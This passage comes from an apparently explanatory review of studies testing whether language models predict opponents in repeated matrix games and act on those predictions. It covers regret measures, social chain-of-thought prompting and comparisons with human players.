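The prompt draws attention to the partner, but it also splits the task in two. GPT-4 otherwise had to predict the partner's move and find the best response within a single token, and it may have failed to alternate because it could not do both at once. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini solved far fewer of TMGBench's games when it had to answer immediately.

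The method also helped with human partners. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, which was prompted with or without social chain-of-thought. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the social chain-of-thought version and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not measurably change. People were also more likely to think the social chain-of-thought version was human.

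These findings are about models that are now several generations old. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) reported GPT-4's failure to alternate in the first version of the study.

### Measuring prediction and response separately

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict others. Researchers assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption is unsafe for language models. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment showed that people don't always use their predictions either.

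Riemer and colleagues define literal theory of mind by a prediction error. If the opponent's moves over *n* rounds are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the model's predictions are *â*₁ to *â*ₙ, the error is

*D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ))

Here φ (phi) specifies what to compare, such as the moves or the goals and beliefs behind them, and *D* measures how far the prediction is from the actual value. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

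They define functional theory of mind by regret:

Σ (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds *t* = 1 to *n*

In this formula, *r*ₜ is the model's payoff in round *t*, and *r*ₜ* is the payoff from the best possible play against the same opponent. Dividing by *n* gives the regret per round.

Suppose the opponent always plays Rock. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of 0. A player who always chooses Paper earns 1 a round, so the random player's regret is 1.

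In Riemer and colleagues' first experiment, the opponent repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds. They compared the language models with a "tabular learner", a short program that records how well each of its actions has scored after each combination of the players' last moves. It tries actions it has little data on, then keeps choosing the one with the best record. It is not given the payoff table.

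| | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had best-responded to its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The middle column follows from the prediction accuracy. A model that plays the best response to a wrongly predicted move either ties, scoring 1 point less than a win, or loses, scoring 2 points less. Each error therefore lowers the score by about 1.5 points on average. At that rate, Llama 2 70B's 3.2% of errors would have lowered its score by 0.048 points a round, but the actual shortfall was 0.971.

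A regret near 1 shows that a model's moves had almost nothing to do with its opponent's, but it does not by itself show random play. A player who always chooses Paper has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, which also averages 1. Some language models do have fixed habits. Akata and colleagues excluded Falcon 40B and the smaller Llama 2 models from their main experiments after finding that these models chose whichever option came first more than 95% of the time. Riemer and colleagues, however, report that the models they tested chose the three moves about equally often.

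The prediction task was also very easy. The model had to complete a sentence about what the other player chose, after up to 99 earlier sentences in which that player had made the same choice, so copying the previous sentence would be right in every round but the first. Llama 2 70B, trained only to continue text, predicted better than its chat version but played worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the split between prediction and action a "knowing-doing gap", but continuing a repetitive text takes little knowledge of the opponent. The experiment supports Riemer and colleagues' claim that a good prediction score is a poor guide to how a model will play, but it is weaker evidence that these models understood their opponents and failed to act on that understanding.

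### Giving the model the answer

Riemer and colleagues next put the model's own prediction into the prompt, as in social chain-of-thought. In rock-paper-scissors, Mixtral's predictions were right 92.0% of the time. Acting on them would have given it a regret of 0.119, but its actual regret was 0.643. In Battle of the Sexes, 97.4% of its predictions were right. Its regret was 2.082, compared with the 0.182 it would have had if it had acted on them.

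In a further test, Llama 3 70B Instruct was given the opponent's actual next move, so it did not need to predict it. The table shows the model's regret per round against opponents who always made the same move.

| Information in the prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 | 1.391 |
| Payoffs, history and the model's own prediction | 0.256 | 1.613 |
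| Payoffs, history and the opponent's actual move | 0.238 | 1.343 |
| The same, with a reminder to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 |
| Opponent's actual move and payoffs, no history | 1.275 | 2.060 |
| Opponent's actual move and history, no payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 |

In Battle of the Sexes, Llama 3 had just read which option the opponent would choose and only had to choose the same one. A mismatch loses 10 or 7 points, so a regret of 1.343 means it chose the wrong option in roughly one round in six. Knowing the opponent's move made almost no difference in this game.

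The two rows with missing information suggest why. Without the history, Llama 3's regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 1.275, worse than that of a player who ignores the opponent. (Riemer and colleagues label this row as if they had added the history, but their discussion makes sense only if they removed it.) Without the payoffs, Llama 3 did about as well as before. It apparently relied on which of its moves had won in earlier rounds and could not work out a best response from the stated payoffs. It had to answer without written reasoning, and the actions were named with meaningless letters, so it could not use its knowledge that paper beats rock.

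Riemer and colleagues also report results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is always the best response to an opponent who never changes its move, so regret in this game measures only how often a model cooperates. To test whether a task requires adaptation, they propose taking the best response to one opponent, using it against another, and measuring how much it loses. With fixed opponents, the average loss is 1.0 a round in rock-paper-scissors and zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who best-responds to any prediction, right or wrong, should therefore have no regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet they report regrets of up to 1.665 for such players, so their figures for this game need more caution than the others.

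The gap was already smaller for Mistral Large 2, the strongest conventional model in the study. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.126 when it was given its own predictions, and would have been 0.081 had it followed them perfectly. In Battle of the Sexes, the gap was still large, at 1.724 versus 0.420.

### A model that won without predicting

The pattern reversed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek R1. Against fixed opponents in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.074, slightly lower than the tabular learner's. But it correctly predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves, and its regret would have been 0.544 if it had played the best response to those predictions.

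Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason damages its ability to predict. General damage is unlikely, since the same model predicted 97.2% of moves in Battle of the Sexes. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it gave the model's own move for the round and then asked what the other player had chosen. This could lead a reasoning model to look for a connection between the two moves where there was none.

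A player could win without predicting its opponent by repeating whatever move had just won. The tabular learner does much the same, and chooses its moves without a separate model of the opponent. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, and they accept that an agent can therefore have it without representing anyone's mental state. By that definition, a program that keeps score of its own moves has better functional theory of mind than any Llama 2 model. Researchers who want to know whether a model reasons about its opponent need games in which repeating a winning move is not enough to win.

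### Why the tit-for-tat results were so uneven

Riemer and colleagues also used opponents that react to the player's last move. They call all these opponents tit-for-tat, although the rule and the best way to play against it differ from game to game. The last two columns give regret per round.

| Game | What the opponent does | Best play | Tabular learner | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Plays the move that beats the player's last move | Change move every round | 0.224 | 0.906 |
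| Battle of the Sexes | Copies the player's last move | Always choose one's own favourite | 0.468 | 0.045 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Copies the player's last move | Cooperate until the last round | 0.248 | 4.789 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who wins with scissors and repeats it faces rock, so repeating a winning move, which worked against fixed opponents, now loses every time. To win every round, the player must choose the move that its last move would have beaten. After scissors, it plays paper, then rock, then scissors again. The distilled R1 model correctly predicted only 38.6% of the moves, barely above chance, and its regret was close to 1. Mixtral, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3 did no better, with regrets ranging from 0.903 to 1.538 across nine prompting methods for each model.

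In Battle of the Sexes, the opponent copies the player's last move, so the best strategy is to always choose one's favourite option, which soon earns 10 points every round. GPT-4 lost 3.5 points a round against Akata and colleagues' program by refusing to alternate, but the same play would have been nearly perfect here. The distilled R1 model's regret of 0.045 is therefore weak evidence that it adapted to its opponent. A player that tries to accommodate its opponent can do very badly. If it also copies the other's last move and the two start on different options, they both switch every round and never choose the same one. This may partly explain why Llama 3's regret reached 5.758 with one prompt.

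Constant defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is another habit that works against fixed opponents but not against responsive ones. It loses about 3 points a round against tit-for-tat, because mutual defection pays 5 and mutual cooperation pays 8. Llama 3's regret was between 2.4 and 2.8 with every prompt, which would fit a player who defects most of the time. The distilled R1 model's reported regret of 4.789 cannot be right with these payoffs, because the worst strategy averages about 5 points a round and the best about 8. That figure would fit near-constant defection if regret had mistakenly been measured against 10 points a round, which no player can keep earning against tit-for-tat.

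Much of the unevenness may therefore come from whether a model's habits happened to suit the opponent. Mistral Large 2 came closest to an exception. After reading three examples of good reasoning, it had a regret of 0.032 in Battle of the Sexes and 0.417 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two games that call for quite different behaviour. But each game had its own examples, and the model's regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.999.

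More experience did not reliably fix these habits. Riemer and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 on games with the usual action names and with neutral letters instead. The usual names often helped in early rounds but hurt later, perhaps because the models kept relying on what they had learned about the well-known game and gave too little weight to their current opponent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, recognising the opponent may be harder than responding to it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate which kind of opponent the model had identified. At the end of almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model had identified the wrong kind. When it identified the opponent correctly, it learned to cooperate in return. Sobotka and colleagues, by contrast,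 found that models often failed to use the beliefs they held internally.

### Is equilibrium play the better target?

A model that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each against an opponent who plays Rock for 100 rounds could be following game theory, because that is the equilibrium strategy. Riemer and colleagues discuss this as the most prominent objection to their view. Supporters of the objection can accept that theory of mind describes how people play and still hold that an AI agent should play the equilibrium strategy, which has an average payoff of zero against any opponent. A player who starts answering Rock with Paper loses that guarantee, since the opponent may be repeating Rock to prepare a switch to Scissors.

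Riemer and colleagues concede the point for a closed system in which all the agents are AI. But language models mostly deal with people, or with other agents that play imperfectly, and a strategy designed for the worst case gives up points that an adaptive player would win against them. An equilibrium also requires everyone to play a best response at the same time, while a model controls only its own choices. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that people may want a partner that adapts to them but not an adversary that exploits them. They think this makes measuring the ability to adapt more important.

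Their reply is convincing for the opponent who always plays Rock, because a player can try Paper at little risk and go back to random play if it starts losing. The objection is weaker still in Battle of the Sexes, which has two equilibria in fixed actions, so a player has no single answer to follow. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 10/17 and gets 70/17, or about 4.1 points a round, which is less than the 7 points from giving in every time. A player who wants to do well therefore has to predict what the partner will do.

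The objection also requires evidence that the older models played the equilibrium deliberately. Llama 3 failed to find the best response even when told its opponent's move, which suggests the simpler explanation that these models could not work one out.

### Watching instead of playing

*Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) separates prediction from action in the opposite way. The model only watches two players compete at rock-paper-scissors and infers which strategies they are using. Wang and Liu argue that a win rate reflects a mix of pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck.

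The list contains 19 strategies. Three always play the same move, 13 choose at random with fixed probabilities, and three beat, lose to or copy the other player's last move. The model sees the list and the history of the match, explains its reasoning, and revises its guess as the match goes on.

Wang and Liu convert each guess into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and compare these with the probabilities that the true strategies imply. They average three measures. Cross-entropy penalises a forecast that gives a low probability to something likely. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the three probabilities. The third measure is the squared error in the expected payoff, which is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. The Brier score can reach 2, when a model is certain of a win and the player is certain to lose, but Wang and Liu take its maximum to be 1 and rescale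 only the other two measures. As a result, the worst forecasts count for more than intended.

Because these measures compare outcomes, a model can score perfectly even if it misidentifies the strategies. For example, two players who always play Rock draw every round, and so do two who always play Paper. Against an opponent who chooses all three moves equally often, every strategy wins, draws and loses a third of the time each. Wang and Liu therefore also report how often the model identifies the strategies correctly.

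This tests only what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind. It may also overstate how well a model predicts while playing, since GPT-4 recognised the alternating pattern two rounds earlier when watching than when playing.

### Do newer models still show the gap?

Nobody appears to have repeated all of Riemer and colleagues' experiments on the leading models of late 2026, but several studies have repeated some of them on newer models. In the closest comparison, Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini for its beliefs in repeated matrix games. Best-responding to its stated beliefs would have raised the model's payoff in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three. Both figures are much smaller than the gap in Llama 2. The three-action figure is close to the result for Rey-Biel's human subjects, about a third of whose actions were not best responses, although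 the games differed.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap outside matrix games. They placed seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, in a simulated household where each agent sees different things and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to realise that another does not know where a bowl is, and tell it the location. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about what other agents knew.

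This contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 45.0% is an average over single attempts, while the zero counts only tasks completed in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro, for example, completed 6.7% of the hard tasks per attempt and answered 63.3% of the questions. Juneja and colleagues also generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed, so low completion rates are unsurprising. On the standard half, neither score was consistently higher. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both, and o3 completed 12.5% and answered 34.2%. A long household task also offers many more chances to fail than a single question, so the two percentages are hard to compare even for one model.

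The clearest progress in matrix games is in rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier study with ten-round games, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance against simple programs, and that GPT-4 did worse than people. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had newer models play 300 rounds against each of 15 programs and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's previous move. Riemer and colleagues' tit-for-tat opponent followed that same rule, and none of their language models did much better than chance against it.

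Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often against the fixed-rule programs than people did. Their advantage came mainly from finding the patterns sooner, since people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history.

Wang and colleagues used an automated search to write short programs that imitate each player's choices, but did not ask the models for predictions. The best simple program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, while those for the two Gemini models track which moves tend to follow which. Nearly all of these programs also keep a table of how well each action has done after each combination of last moves, much as Riemer and colleagues' tabular learner does. The newer models' higher win rates are good evidence that they respond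 to what their opponents do, but don't show how much of that response depends on prediction. Against the most complex of the fixed-rule opponents, even the strongest models won about as often as they would have by chance, and so did people.

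## Can models keep up with an opponent who is also modelling them?

A player who finds a fixed pattern in an opponent's moves can exploit it for the rest of the game. But an opponent who notices the player repeating a winning move will start to counter it, so the player then has to consider what the opponent has noticed. Human opponents adapt in this way naturally, but nobody knows how many steps of reasoning they take. When the opponent is a program that follows explicit rules, the experimenters choose that number themselves.

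*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to compare language models with people in two games. Its 2,099 model participants are separate runs of only four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The researchers told the 251 people that their opponent was another person.

### Learning from an opponent's moves

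In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns a point by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. The employer wants to inspect when the employee shirks and not when the employee works.

The simplest way for an employee to learn to play this game is reinforcement learning. The employee keeps a running value for each action and moves it towards the latest payoff, without considering the employer.

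In fictitious play, the employee instead keeps an estimate, *p*, of the probability that the employer will not inspect. After each round,

new *p* = *p* + η × (outcome − *p*)

The outcome is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and η (eta) sets how fast the estimate changes. The employee works when *p* is below 0.5 and shirks when it is above, which requires only a first-order belief.

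Influence play adds the effect of the employee's own move on the employer:

new *p* = *p* + η × (outcome − *p*) + κ × (own move − *q*)

The employee's own move counts as 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The new quantity, *q*, is a second-order belief, the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thinks the employee is to work. If the employee works when the employer did not expect it, the employer should become more trusting and inspect less, so *p* goes up. The weight κ (kappa) sets the size of this effect, and if it is zero, influence play becomes fictitious play.

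Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.2. In Sohail and colleagues' version of the game, an employer who is equally likely to inspect or not must believe that the employee works one time in five, so *q* is 0.2. In the first round, the employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns a point.

- A reinforcement learner works again, because working paid.
- A fictitious player lowers *p* to 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 and also works again, because the employer seems likely to inspect.
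- An influence player makes the same reduction but adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, which brings *p* to 0.51. This player shirks, expecting the employer to relax after seeing an employee at work.

The reinforcement learner and the fictitious player make the same choice for different reasons, so researchers need long sequences of choices to tell them apart. *The social brain* reports that Hampton and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, fictitious play and influence play, and found that influence play best described how people played a competitive inspection game.

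### Programs with a chosen depth

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) describe a family of programs called *k*-ToM, where *k* is the order of the program's reasoning. They used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider.

A 0-ToM program estimates how likely its opponent is to choose each place, based on past choices, and usually plays the best response. In its simplest form, this is fictitious play. A 1-ToM program assumes that its opponent is 0-ToM. It simulates how that opponent would update its estimates after seeing the program's own moves, then uses the simulation to predict the opponent's next choice and respond to it. It also estimates how quickly the opponent updates and how noisy its choices are. A 2-ToM program allows for either a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM opponent, so it simulates both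 and gives more weight to whichever has better predicted the opponent's moves.

Suppose a seeker has looked on the left three times in a row. A 0-ToM hider expects left again and hides on the right. A 1-ToM seeker anticipates this and looks on the right. A 2-ToM hider that has concluded the seeker is 1-ToM therefore hides on the left.

Devaine and colleagues had people play against these programs, describing the game either as hide and seek with the others in the room or as a choice between two slot machines. The feedback was the same in both cases, but people beat the more sophisticated programs when they thought they were playing hide and seek and lost to them when they thought they were gambling. People apparently needed to think of the choices as coming from someone with intentions before they could work them out. Researchers have since tested GPT-5.4 against *k*-ToM programs too.

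### The inspection game

Sohail and colleagues had every participant play the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that used influence play with some added randomness. The table shows the average points per round, how often participants worked, and how often they changed their choice from one round to the next. Sohail and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with social chain-of-thought because it already reasons before answering.

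| Participant | Points per round | Worked | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 with social chain-of-thought | 0.556 | 47% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek with social chain-of-thought | 0.502 | 40% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with social chain-of-thought | 0.448 | 23% | 22% |

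An employee who tosses a coin every round averages 0.5 points a round, whatever the employer does. People averaged only 0.045 points a round more than that, which adds up to about seven points over the whole game. GPT-5 gained about five. These margins are small but too consistent to be luck, and GPT-5's score did not differ measurably from people's.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did much worse than a coin flip would have, because they shirked almost every time, even after the employer program learned to inspect them. GPT-4 showed the same kind of rigidity when it did not take turns in Battle of the Sexes, but in this game the opponent punished it.

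Social chain-of-thought raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.185 points a round, but 0.129 of that only brought the model up to what it would have scored by tossing a coin. It could have gained that much by breaking its habit of shirking, without any insight into the employer. The remaining 0.056 is better evidence that GPT-4.1 anticipated what the employer would do. DeepSeek gained 0.143, which only brought it level with the coin toss.

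### Who turned the prediction into a move?

Sohail and colleagues give two descriptions of how a prediction became a move under social chain-of-thought. In their methods section, they write that models predicted the opponent's choice "before making their choice", which suggests that the model also chose the move. In a figure caption, they write that the model was "instead asked to predict" and that the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice", which could mean that the experimenters' software chose the move.

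The difference matters because Riemer and colleagues distinguish predicting an opponent from adapting to one. If the software chose the moves, the scores with social chain-of-thought measure only the models' predictions, so the higher scores do not show that the models learned to act on those predictions.

The results fit either reading. In this game, an employee who best-responds to a prediction earns a point exactly when the prediction is right, so the average payoff equals the share of correct predictions. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did not differ from chance, and Gemini did worse. With social chain-of-thought, GPT-4.1's payoff was above 0.5 (0.556), DeepSeek's was close to it (0.502), and Gemini's was below it (0.448).

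This explains how Gemini's payoff could rise even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss. Its payoff had been 0.284, so acting on even poor predictions was an improvement. The new payoff was still below 0.5, and Gemini would have earned more by acting against its predictions. The increase is therefore not evidence that Gemini understood the employer.

### Rock-paper-scissors against three levels

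For rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues used opponents from Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), who developed them in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. These programs build on the fact that people tend to repeat themselves. Each move has an "attraction", which rises when a player makes that move and fades when the player makes others:

new attraction = old attraction + α × (1 or 0 − old attraction)

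The term in brackets uses 1 for the move just made and 0 for the other two, and α sets how much recent moves count. The level-0 program plays whichever of its own moves has the highest attraction. The level-1 program predicts that the player will repeat a favourite move, and plays what beats it. The level-2 program predicts that the player will play what beats the program's own favourite move, and plays what beats that. For example, if it has been playing paper, it predicts scissors and plays rock. All three programs sometimes deviate from their rules, which makes them seem more human.

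Sohail and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek, replacing the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z. Human participants played 40 rounds against opponents at each level of sophistication, while each run of a model faced only one level. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every level. Its score rose by 0.057 points a round for each extra level, while people's scores fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233.

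Social chain-of-thought did not measurably change DeepSeek's overall score, but it halved the rate at which the score fell as opponents became more sophisticated, to 0.116 points per level. DeepSeek must therefore have done worse against the simplest opponent and better against the most sophisticated one.

The comparison put people at a disadvantage. They had three seconds to choose and saw no record of earlier rounds, while the language models had no time limit and saw the last ten rounds. People also played online, as part of a two-hour study. Buergi and colleagues tested people in a laboratory and paid them according to their score. About 79% of those people could reason deeply enough to counter the level-2 program, according to a model fitted to their choices. By the same measure, only 80 of the 184 people (43%) in Sohail and colleagues' sample could do so, compared with 174 of 188 sets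 of GPT-5 games (93%). GPT-5 would probably still look strong beside the laboratory group, but its lead might well be smaller.

### Beating a level-2 program without three steps

A player needs three steps of reasoning to answer a level-2 opponent by thinking about its thinking. In rock-paper-scissors, three steps lead back to the program's favourite move, so that move is the correct level-3 answer. If the favourite is paper, one step gives scissors, two give rock, and three give paper again.

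If α is 0.5 and there is no randomness, the program's last move always has the highest attraction. After paper, the program expects scissors and plays rock. After rock, it expects paper and plays scissors, and after scissors, it expects rock and plays paper. It keeps repeating paper, rock, scissors, so a player who copies its last move wins every round.

In this example, the program's moves don't depend on the player's moves. Buergi and colleagues point out that even-numbered levels base their reasoning on their own past moves, and odd-numbered levels on the other player's. The level-2 program assumes a player who reasons about it, but it doesn't use the actual player's moves. Of the three opponents, only the level-1 program responds to the player's choices. It closely resembles an opponent in Riemer and colleagues' experiment that chose whichever move would have beaten the player's last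 one. Their models did little better than chance against that opponent.

GPT-5's success at all three levels is still good evidence of adaptation, because no single rule beats all three. For instance, playing the move that beats the opponent's last move works against level 0 but loses to level 2 in the example above. However, a player could find the right rule for each opponent by noticing which moves tend to follow which, as the Gemini models seemed to do in Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' study. This might also explain why GPT-5 did best against level 2, since a repeating cycle is easy to spot in a ten-round history. A four-move game, which Buergi and colleagues used in some of their experiments, would be a better test for language models because it makes copying different from level-3 play.

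### What a fitted model can show

Sohail and colleagues also tried to identify the strategies behind the choices. They wrote each candidate strategy as a formula that gives a probability to every choice, fitted the formula to part of the data, and checked how well it predicted the remaining choices. In the inspection game, influence play best predicted the choices of people, of GPT-5, and of GPT-4.1 and Gemini with social chain-of-thought. Reinforcement learning was the best predictor for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt.

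Influence play predicted people's choices only slightly better than a baseline that used how often each person worked but not what had happened in the game. Influence play assigned their actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of about 54.4%, compared with 54.1% for the baseline. For GPT-5, the figures were about 57% and 53%. In both cases, most of what determines each choice remains unexplained.

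*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly close results for 122 people, some with brain injuries, who played the same game. On a measure where lower is better, influence play scored 306.3, reinforcement learning 307.4 and fictitious play 308.4. Still, people with a higher κ earned more, with a correlation of 0.52, so κ seems to capture something useful about how people play.

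The best-fitting strategy can also be a poor description of a player's behaviour, because it only has to fit better than the other candidates. Sohail and colleagues checked this by having each fitted model play the game itself. The reinforcement learner fitted to DeepSeek worked 66% of the time, while DeepSeek itself worked 1%. The influence player fitted to people closely matched how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned.

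For GPT-5, the fitted influence player matched the first and last of these but not the switching. It switched in 42.6% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53.1%. A player who worked at random 34% of the time would switch in 45% of rounds, so GPT-5 switched more than a random player and its fitted model switched less. This matters because Hsieh and colleagues treat alternating between working and shirking as the mark of influence play. The fitted model therefore does not reproduce the behaviour that would suggest GPT-5 was trying to influence the employer.

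Sohail and colleagues analysed play in rock-paper-scissors with CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a model from Buergi and colleagues. It assumes that a player assigns a probability to each level the opponent might have, updates these probabilities after every round, and responds to the resulting prediction. It estimates what the player believed in each round from the choices alone. By this measure, GPT-5 usually played one level above each opponent it faced. People and DeepSeek did so clearly only against level-0 opponents.

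These estimates are indirect. Sohail and colleagues left out 45% of rounds because no level had an estimated probability above one half. Once they allowed for CHASE's greater complexity, a related model of layered reasoning about the opponent fitted GPT-5's play better than CHASE did. In their study of people, Devaine and colleagues had included a model that simply learns which moves follow which. Sohail and colleagues did not, so their comparison can't rule out that GPT-5 spotted patterns.

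If participants win points by playing one level above the opponent, those who did it more often should have scored higher. For GPT-5, the correlation between the two was 0.12 with one way of counting and −0.07 with another, and neither differed reliably from zero. This may be because runs of the same model are so alike that there is little variation to explain. People varied much more, but their correlations were only 0.16 and 0.18, which also did not differ reliably from zero. The measure may be noisy, or players may have won many of their points in some other way.

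Social chain-of-thought also changed which model fitted DeepSeek best, from CHASE to fictitious play. Fictitious play always takes one step of reasoning, so by the study's own measure the prompt made DeepSeek's reasoning less adaptive in this game. In the inspection game, the prompt had moved DeepSeek's best fit up from reinforcement learning to fictitious play.

### Can two learning models settle down?

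Each of these programs kept the same rule throughout a game. When two language models play each other, both may be learning, so each may have to predict an opponent that keeps changing. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that such players still end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they meet certain conditions.

Kang calls a player "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions. First, it starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to strategies that predicted the observed moves. Second, it eventually plays a nearly best response to what it then expects its opponent to do. It may make mistakes early on, and it never has to respond well to situations that don't arise.

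The proof treats an opponent's way of learning as part of its strategy. For example, a player that cooperates until it has seen three defections changes its behaviour but follows the same rule throughout. The other player's forecasts of future play become accurate if its initial probabilities don't rule out what actually happens, a condition known as a grain of truth. Two players who forecast each other accurately and respond nearly as well as possible are therefore close to an equilibrium.

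Because language models choose partly at random, Kang assumes that a model picks one possible opponent strategy at random, according to its current probabilities, and best-responds to that, rather than calculating an exact best response. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, this lowers the model's payoff by at most one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the model gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02, so the randomness matters less as the model learns.

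Real models may not meet these conditions. Sohail and colleagues note that language models update their beliefs inconsistently. The grain of truth condition is also hard to meet when the opponent is modelling the player too. Two 2-ToM programs facing each other would each treat the other as 0-ToM or 1-ToM, so neither would have the other's true strategy on its list.

The theorem also excludes games in which every player needs to hide its move. Kang informally describes these games as those with no equilibrium in fixed actions, such as rock-paper-scissors. By that description, the inspection game is excluded too, because one side always wants to switch. The theorem therefore does not apply to either game that Sohail and colleagues used.

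Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach or how long they will take. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation backed by a credible threat of punishment if the players care enough about the future. Kang proves a separate result for social chain-of-thought, which looks only one move ahead. If all players use it and their predictions become accurate, they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

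### What the self-play tests check

Kang tested the theory by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and a game about price promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. Kang compared three methods: direct answers with the model's reasoning switched off, social chain-of-thought, and a procedure based on the theorem. The table shows the ranges across the five games for rounds 190 to 200.

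| What counted as success | Direct answers | Social chain-of-thought | Theorem-based procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| The cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same, without being told the payoffs | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row is an easy test, because two copies that defected in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would score 100%. The second row's prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. Social chain-of-thought failed completely, as the theory would predict.

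The near-perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence of Qwen's ability than they seem. Kang supplied the grain of truth by giving Qwen a short list of possible strategies that included the opponent's real one, and Qwen only had to choose a label from it. The procedure then selected the best response by simulating how several replies would do against that strategy. The tests show that a language model can recognise the opponent's strategy from a list when the rest of the system handles the other steps, and that the whole system then behaves as the theorem predicts.

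These results do not show that an ordinary reasoning model meets the theorem's conditions by itself. Kang did not include a version of Qwen that used its normal reasoning without this procedure. A test of the conditions would require the model to come up with the opponent's possible strategies and work out its own reply.

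## Where between evidence and action does the reasoning break?

Asking a model what it expects its opponent to do can help explain a bad move, but the model may report its prediction inaccurately. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also look inside the model for its belief about the opponent, alter that belief, and see whether the move changes.

### Probes and steering

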